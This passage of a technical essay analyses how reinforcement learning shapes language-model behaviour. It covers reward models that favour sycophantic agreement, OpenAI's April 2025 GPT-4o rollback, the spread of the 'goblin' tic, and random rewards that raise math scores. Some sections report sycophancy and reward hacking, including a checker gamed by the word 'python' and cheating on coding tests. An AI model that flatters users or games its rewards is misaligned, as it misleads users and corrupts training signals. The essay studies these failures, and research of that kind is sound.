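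For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion, and Beaver with 7 billion. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones didn't seem to do better. It was slightly higher for prompts that challenged an earlier answer.

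The two instructions behind these proportions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that favours an encouraging tone would therefore appear to favour agreement. Some of the prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief.

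The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had scored higher on average, and applied best-of-n sampling to a model that had not written those responses, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 after SFT. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The gap in average reward therefore predicted the direction of the change. The theory's prediction of the size of the change remains largely untested.

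They also compared the Llama model with a version trained further with PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the theory because it involves a single pair of models, and the measured gap favoured correction on most prompts. Sycophancy could still increase overall if agreement rose more on the remaining prompts than it fell on the majority, or if the PPO training used a reward with different biases.

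Earlier experiments at Anthropic also found both increases and decreases in sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tracked several kinds of sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of the chatbot Claude 2. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition of mistakes in an earlier Claude model. This is consistent with the theory, because the covariance depends on the starting model's responses as well as on the reward. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed too.

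How well an answer corrects the user also affects its score. In a test with 266 common misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were much more persuasive than typical ones.

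Bhattacharjee and colleagues watched a bias grow step by step, but with a language model as the judge instead of people. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers used GRPO to train one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that favoured its opposite.

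After 10 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when all 20 values increased inappropriate agreement. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, some copies agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts and others less often. The effect was also small compared with the model's general tendency to agree, since a copy trained with neutral instructions agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time.

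### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy but otherwise changes as little as possible. Among all the policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief:

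λ(x) = max{ 0, (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

In the example with scores of 1 and 0.5, λ is 0.5 at any β. Subtracting it from the score of agreeing answers gives both kinds of answer the same score, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. If the reward discourages agreement, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

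The penalty requires two things that developers often lack: knowledge of which prompts contain a false belief, and a detector that can tell whether a response endorses that belief. Without the first, developers would have to penalise all agreement, which would also discourage the policy from confirming true beliefs. Detection is difficult when a response endorses the belief only through what it emphasises or leaves out. Because the policy trains against the detector as well as the reward model, it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

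Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore describes a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average sycophancy from increasing, but sycophancy could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. Shapira and colleagues derived these penalties mathematically and left it to later work to test whether they preserve the other benefits of RLHF.

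Some earlier evidence suggests that a penalty of this kind can work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to select among up to 32 comments on a poem that the user had said they liked or disliked. Selecting from more comments made the user's opinion matter more with the original reward, but less with the penalised one.

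They tested the penalty only with best-of-n sampling, which selects from responses that an unchanged model has already written. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to write new kinds of response that the probe misses. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

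By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That week OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous."

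The second post, on 2 May, explained that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how memory was used and incorporated newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

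Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings.

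The clearest warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

According to a *New York Times* account relayed by The Decoder, the version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. That warning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing.

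OpenAI's own guidelines already opposed sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, has a section against it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release checks and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early.

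### How far the theory explains the update

The covariance result helps explain why several changes that look harmless could cause a problem together. Suppose the main reward signal scores correcting answers 0.3 points higher on average, while users' ratings score agreeing answers 0.5 points higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, correction has an advantage of 0.1 points. If they make up half, agreement has an advantage of 0.1 points. With 30% agreeing answers at the start, β = 4 and no variation in reward within each group, the first mixture reduces agreement to 22% and the second increases it to 39%. Similarly, several changes may each reduce the advantage of correction without reversing it, but reverse it when combined.

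The theory also suggests why ratings from users might be riskier than comparisons by hired labellers. The person who clicks thumbs-up usually wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. Their results about labellers concern comparisons between two responses, so they don't apply directly to a thumbs-up, which rates only one. Theorem 1 still applies, since it holds for any reward. It also covers flattery and the encouragement of anger if g measures those behaviours, although the paper's experiments tested only agreement with a user's suggestion or challenge.

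Some of the change may not have come from the reward. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, by adding a short profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21 points in the smaller GPT-4o mini. The users and their profiles were artificial, so the test doesn't show how much memory contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025.

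The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the system prompt as an emergency fix, so a difference doesn't show that the earlier version caused the problem.

OpenAI's two posts don't give the weights of the reward signals, the strength of the KL penalty or the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update. They also don't report whether OpenAI tried training the model without the thumbs-up signal, or what happened if it did. The theory therefore fits OpenAI's account, but outsiders can't use it to work out how much of the change came from the new signal.

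OpenAI also didn't say in the posts whether it repeated the training run. If the combined reward did favour agreement, another random seed would probably have produced a similarly sycophantic model. Averaging several reward models trained on the same ratings would not have removed the preference they shared. OpenAI could have checked for this preference more directly by using the combined reward, before training began, to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. This requires only a set of prompts containing known false beliefs and a few dozen sampled answers to each.

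## How the word “goblin” spread through OpenAI's models

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to one of its reward signals. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, though this did little harm. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company identified the reward that caused the habit, and how the habit spread to answers where that reward had never applied.

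### From GPT-5.1 to the Nerdy personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming.

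A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in the word's use. In a Hacker News post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained that the word appeared in more than half of their conversations, in phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One of them, "Nerdy", used a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, wise mentor and undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

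OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the models had picked it up from an internet trend. But the Nerdy prompt asks for whimsy, so it would probably have made the word somewhat more common in Nerdy answers even if no reward had favoured goblins. And a third of the mentions came from answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because the word had become more common from one release to the next.

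### Why no evaluation caught it

The models' overuse of "goblin" didn't cause a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric, as many faults do. An answer that contains one "little goblin" can still be correct, safe and helpful, so an evaluation that grades answers one at a time wouldn't normally mark it down. The overuse is only apparent across many answers, and people have no reason to count a particular word until they suspect a problem with it. The training reward couldn't reveal the habit either, because mentioning goblins tended to increase the reward.

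Even a large relative increase can be hard to notice when a word is rare. If one answer in 10,000 mentioned goblins at first, a 175% rise would bring the rate to 2.75 in 10,000. A test with 1,000 answers would most likely contain no mention of goblins before or after the rise.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, shows how easily a direct test can miss such a habit. The post asked five OpenAI models for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", and topics in a conversation about fantasy, repeating each request ten times. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin, while the older GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" as its favourite word eight times out of ten. The post took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI's later explanation pointed to RLHF. Ten answers to a question are too few to reveal a rare habit, and a request for a single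 word leaves no room for a metaphor, which is where OpenAI had seen the creatures.

### Comparing outputs to the same task

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to examine a model's outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs containing neither. Training with GRPO produces data for such comparisons because it samples a group of responses to each prompt.

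Comparing answers within a task matters because tasks differ in how often their answers use "goblin" and in how highly those answers score. Suppose answers about fantasy games often use the word and generally earn high rewards, while answers about tax rarely use it and earn low ones. In the pooled data, answers with "goblin" would score higher even if the word had no effect on the reward. Comparing answers to the same question removes that difference.

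The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets. The Deep Feed (2026) misreported it as the size of the advantage, writing that the reward scored outputs with creature words "76.2% more favorably". OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, which could have been tiny in most datasets. The figure also isn't the share of outputs that mentioned a goblin, or the share of goblin outputs that scored well.

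The strength of this evidence depends on how many datasets OpenAI audited, which it doesn't say. For example, 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21. If each dataset were equally likely to favour either kind of output, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. If it was 80 out of 105, chance is practically ruled out. OpenAI also picked this signal because it stood out from others, so a lucky result is somewhat more likely than these calculations assume.

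A paired comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because outputs containing it may also have been more playful in other ways. One could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. The distinction hardly matters for the policy, since training also makes it more likely to use words that merely accompany what the reward measures.

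It isn't clear why a reward for a nerdy style would favour goblins, but an older case may be similar. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, until it steered every text towards a wedding party. The proposed explanation was that the sentiment predictor was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Creature words may likewise have been an unusually reliable sign of playfulness.

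Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that human evaluators ranked playful responses higher, but human judges may not have been involved. OpenAI's own account mentions only a reward signal, without explaining whether it came from a reward model trained on people's choices or from a model that graded answers by written instructions. People may have liked the goblins in the first case, but perhaps nobody did in the second.

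### How the habit reached other answers

The Nerdy reward applied only in training examples with the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without that prompt. Their use increased by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. For example, if the share of answers containing these words doubled from 1% to 2% with the prompt, it would also roughly double without it, such as from 0.01% to 0.02%.

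A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict this spread, because it adjusts the probabilities for each prompt separately. Under that formula, a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts would leave answers to all other prompts unchanged.

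In a simple model, one parameter raises the log-odds of "goblin" in every answer and another raises them only in Nerdy answers. Rewarding goblins in Nerdy answers increases both parameters equally. If each rises by 0.5 and the word remains rare, it becomes about 2.7 times as common in Nerdy answers and about 1.6 times as common elsewhere. OpenAI found nearly equal growth in the two groups, which in this model would mean that almost all of the change was in the shared parameter. Real networks are far more complicated, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's model learned very little that was specific to the Nerdy prompt.

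Parallel growth could also have a different cause, such as a second reward that favoured creature words everywhere. A training run without the Nerdy reward would show whether it does, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread independently, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that all mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt with every example. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others, and Llama in 60% and 51%.

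When the researchers used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 62 percentage points higher than elsewhere. Across 120 models trained on goblins and three other behaviours, a behaviour tended to spread less if, before training, its system prompt moved the model's internal activity further from what it was with no system prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

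A further experiment suggests why goblins may have spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Training the model to mention goblins under one of three system prompts gave a rate of 64% under that prompt and only 0.4% elsewhere. When the researchers first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, the same later training gave 73% under that prompt and 68% elsewhere. The first stage alone had produced 46% elsewhere, but the later training now raised the rate there too. The same may have happened to OpenAI's models if they already mentioned goblins in ordinary answers when a new round of training began.

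### Outputs that return as training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as SFT data.
5. The model produces the word even more readily.

The first three steps can happen within a single training run, and they are enough to spread the habit to answers without the Nerdy prompt. The last two can pass the habit to a new model, even one that is never trained on the original reward. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

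Selecting training outputs with a reward that favours a word can make the word more common from one model to the next, even without reinforcement learning. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a goblin. If developers take a random sample, a model that learns to reproduce it will mention goblins about 1% of the time. If they instead keep the best of every four, and an output with a goblin always beats one without, 3.9% of the selected outputs will contain one. If the next model reproduces this rate and developers select from its outputs in the same way, the share rises to 15%, and after a third round to 47%.

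Reuse can also remove the system prompt. If an answer written under the Nerdy prompt becomes a training example without that prompt, the next model learns it as an ordinary way to answer. OpenAI doesn't explain how it selected the rollouts for SFT or whether it kept their system prompts.

GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. The reused outputs in its SFT data are an obvious possible explanation. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its training may still have included the Nerdy reward. The increase therefore doesn't show how much the reused outputs contributed.

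### The fixes and the missing experiment

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words in GPT-5.4's answers became less common. Retiring it removed the setting that produced most of the goblins but did not change the model itself. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. Such a filter only works on words that someone has already identified, so a habit with no telltale word, such as a recurring sentence rhythm, would be harder to find and remove.

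These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed the references to goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub. OpenAI also published a command that let users remove it.

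An instruction may not fully override a trained behavior. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a model they had trained to accept harmful requests still accepted 26% of them when instructed in the system prompt to refuse.

A penalty during training worked better. The usual KL penalty applies to the training prompts, so the researchers added one for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. Under other prompts, the share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 39% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 51% to 6% for Llama, while the habit remained under the training prompt. Mixing in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt worked about as well. Reused outputs can spread a habit, but they can also limit it if they come from a model that doesn't have it. A similar penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on coding problems, where it reduced cheating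 on the tests from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%.

Outsiders have confirmed that GPT models began using creature words such as "goblin" more often, but they can't check why, because the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI's internal records. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, posted a plot of creature words in the answers of successive GPT models on its own site, where no instruction suppressed them, and wrote that the effect was real. The text of OpenAI's post gives no margins of error or absolute rates, so the 175% rise it reports could have started from almost nothing.

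OpenAI also reports no experiment that isolates the steps of the loop. One could train four versions of a model, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without reused outputs, and count how often each mentions goblins. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would show whether the reward reliably leads to goblins or might lead to a different creature in another run.

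## Language models trained on random rewards

OpenAI's reward was higher for outputs with creature words, so training had a real difference to amplify. But a policy can also come to favour one of two equally rewarded answers because it happened to sample that one first.

### How sampling noise feeds on itself

Suppose a policy chooses between two equally good answers that both always earn a reward of 1. The policy has a score for each answer and chooses the first with probability σ(d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Both scores start at zero, so each answer starts with a probability of 0.5. The step size is 0.5, and the update does not subtract a *baseline*, such as the expected reward, from each reward.

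When the first answer has probability p, drawing it raises its score by 0.5 · (1 − p) and lowers the other score by the same amount, so d rises by 1 − p. Drawing the second answer lowers d by p. The average change in d is therefore

p · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · p = 0

The update favours neither answer on average, but a training run is a single sequence of draws. If the policy draws the first answer once, that answer's probability rises to about 0.62, and a second draw in a row raises it to about 0.71. The chance that the first three draws are all the same is 44%, compared with 25% if the probabilities had stayed at 0.5. Drawing the other answer would undo much of the change, but each draw of the first answer makes that less likely.

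A policy that settles on one of two equally good answers loses variety but no reward. If one answer is worse, the policy can get stuck on it. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained policies to choose between actions that earned 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1, which amounts to adding 1 to both rewards. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the share that settled on the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes bigger steps after sampling a rare action, and they proved a more favourable result for the ordinary gradient. They attribute the failures to on-policy data, because a policy made worse by one update collects data that lead to more bad updates.

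In the example with two equally good answers, a baseline of 1 removes the problem because every advantage is zero and the policy stays at 0.5. Chung and colleagues showed that baselines do more than reduce noise by comparing two that made the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, runs committed early and sometimes to the wrong action, while with the higher one they kept trying alternatives and all found the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that subtracting the expected reward can ensure that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

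Random rewards make the updates noisy again. If a coin flip decides whether an answer earns 1 or 0, the expected reward is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which makes a typical advantage about +1 or −1. In the example, drawing the first answer once moves its probability to 0.62 if the reward is 1 and to 0.38 if it is 0. The average update is still zero, so one would expect the policy to change randomly without improving.

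### Rewards from a checker

In RLHF, the reward is a network's estimate of what people would prefer. With verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the policy's code on tests, and returns 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that such rewards are cheap, need no human labels and are reputed to be hard to game.

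But checkers make mistakes too. Programs that compare answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

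Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If its errors are otherwise random, a wrong answer earns ρ₊ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₋. The average advantage of being correct is the difference:

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

J is 1 for a perfect checker and about 0.5 for the language model above. As long as J is positive, random errors tend to cancel out over many samples, and training still moves towards correct answers, though more slowly. In one surveyed study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under accurate rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

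Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. In another study, a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Such an error does more harm if the policy already produces the trigger fairly often, because training then has more examples to reinforce.

A coin flip accepts half of all answers, whether they are correct or wrong, so J is 0. On this account, a model should learn nothing from training on coin flips.

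### A gain of 21 points from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. They trained it with GRPO on a separate set of questions and changed only the reward between runs.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
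|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip says so | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The gain from coin-flip rewards is about 107 more correct answers out of 500, far too many to be measurement noise. Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when Shao and colleagues set the reward probability to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. When every response earned 0, the model didn't change, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses and there were none.

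The coin-flip reward contains no useful information, but the reward for incorrect answers may contain some. Many of the wrong answers are close to the right one, and a response has to state a readable answer to match one of them.

Other models responded differently to the same random rewards. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, changed little and improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models, from Meta, gained little or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Since the random rewards were equally uninformative for every model, the gain must depend on something in the model or the training procedure.

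### A habit the model already had

Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output it predicted. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. During the training, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

Training seems to have selected a better method from those the model already had. Shao and colleagues tested this by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered most other models' scores. OLMo2-7B-SFT, for instance, already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

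The code habit can explain only part of the gain. If the model had used code for every question and stayed at 60.9% accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the observed gain. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, format rewards stopped helping, but rewards for incorrect answers still produced their full gain on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

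The starting score also understated what the model could do. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as training on coin-flip rewards did. In a critique of the baselines in this and other papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

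### Whether clipping supplies the direction

When coin flips decide the rewards, the average advantage is zero, so something else must push the model towards a useful habit it already has. Shao and colleagues suspected *clipping*, which GRPO and PPO both use to limit how much one batch of data can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Once training on a batch has multiplied a rewarded token's probability by more than 1.2, GRPO's formula stops pushing it up.

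This upper limit never affects a token that already has a probability above 83%, since 1.2 times that would exceed 100%. It restricts only less likely tokens. Shao and colleagues therefore argue that random rewards strengthen what the model already tended to write.

The team turned clipping off in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch, so that the clipping limit never applied. Over 650 steps, the models without clipping showed no reliable rise in accuracy or the use of code. But their results varied widely with the random seed, and some runs improved a lot by chance. In 2025 the team left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the revised version of February 2026 they present clipping as the explanation.

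In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the update is noise that averages zero, so much of it cancels over time, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. If the steps are independent, the push's total effect matches that of noise 17 times as large after about 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that a model can improve without it.

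Chen and colleagues also found that clipping made the policy's answers less varied, while training without it made them more varied. Accuracy rose in some runs both with and without clipping, so growing confidence doesn't explain the gains either. Clipping did keep training stable. A Llama model trained without it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then lost its gains around step 150 when the updates became too large.

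### Benchmark questions in the pretraining data

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may also have contained the questions used to evaluate it, perhaps with their answers, a problem called *benchmark contamination*. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found substantial MATH-500 contamination in Qwen's mathematics models, and proposed that random rewards mostly strengthen solutions the model has memorised.

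The results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this. On the 2024 questions, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has 30 questions a year, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

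*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treated questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. But a model that merely started using code more often would also get new questions right, so this way of choosing questions assumes part of what the study set out to explain.

Memorised answers can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions. But the model stopped writing code when they retold the questions as a different story. They suspect that its pretraining data contained many solutions that used code. If so, the model may have learned which method goes with which style of question, which would be more than memorising a test but less than knowing mathematics.

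Chen and colleagues cite two results to argue that contamination doesn't explain the gain. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen MATH-500, didn't improve in the same way. This suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce the gain. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model did improve, but this is less convincing because, by their own account, the models behind it were contaminated with MATH-500 too.

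Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained versions of OLMo2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, and some runs with random rewards still improved greatly. Because the problems were new, leaked answers can't explain those gains, although they may explain some of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how accurate the model already is. If 14 of 16 responses to a question are correct, coin flips can't reward many wrong ones. They measure the damage by adding up the rewards of the correct responses after subtracting the group's average reward. With accurate rewards, this total is

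n · (16 − n) / 16

for n correct responses, or 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Coin flips reduce the total to zero on average, so they do less damage when most responses are already right.

This explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. Coin-flip rewards remove the whole average signal for both strong and weak models, and a model that loses less hasn't improved. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with two correct responses out of 16 loses no more than one with 14.

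The experiments support a link between question difficulty and improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on fairly easy questions, but when trained on past AIME questions, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement over 20 passes through the data. Two stronger models did improve early on with the AIME questions. Perhaps training makes a model give its usual answer more consistently, which helps only when that answer is right.

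### The learner and its prompts

Mao and colleagues compared two saved versions of the same OLMo2 model to separate the quality of the responses from the properties of the model trained on them. One version was saved at the end of initial training on mostly web text. The other was saved after *mid-training*, a later stage on more selected data, had begun. They stored responses from each version, attached random rewards, and trained both versions on the same responses and rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs on the synthetic arithmetic problems.

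| Responses from | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best final accuracy | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference between the two versions. But the average gains are much smaller than the best ones. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the total gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average.

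The effect also did not last as mid-training continued. Across 12 mid-training versions, each trained on its own responses in the usual way, the average change per version ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. In the version with the largest average gain, only four of eight runs succeeded.

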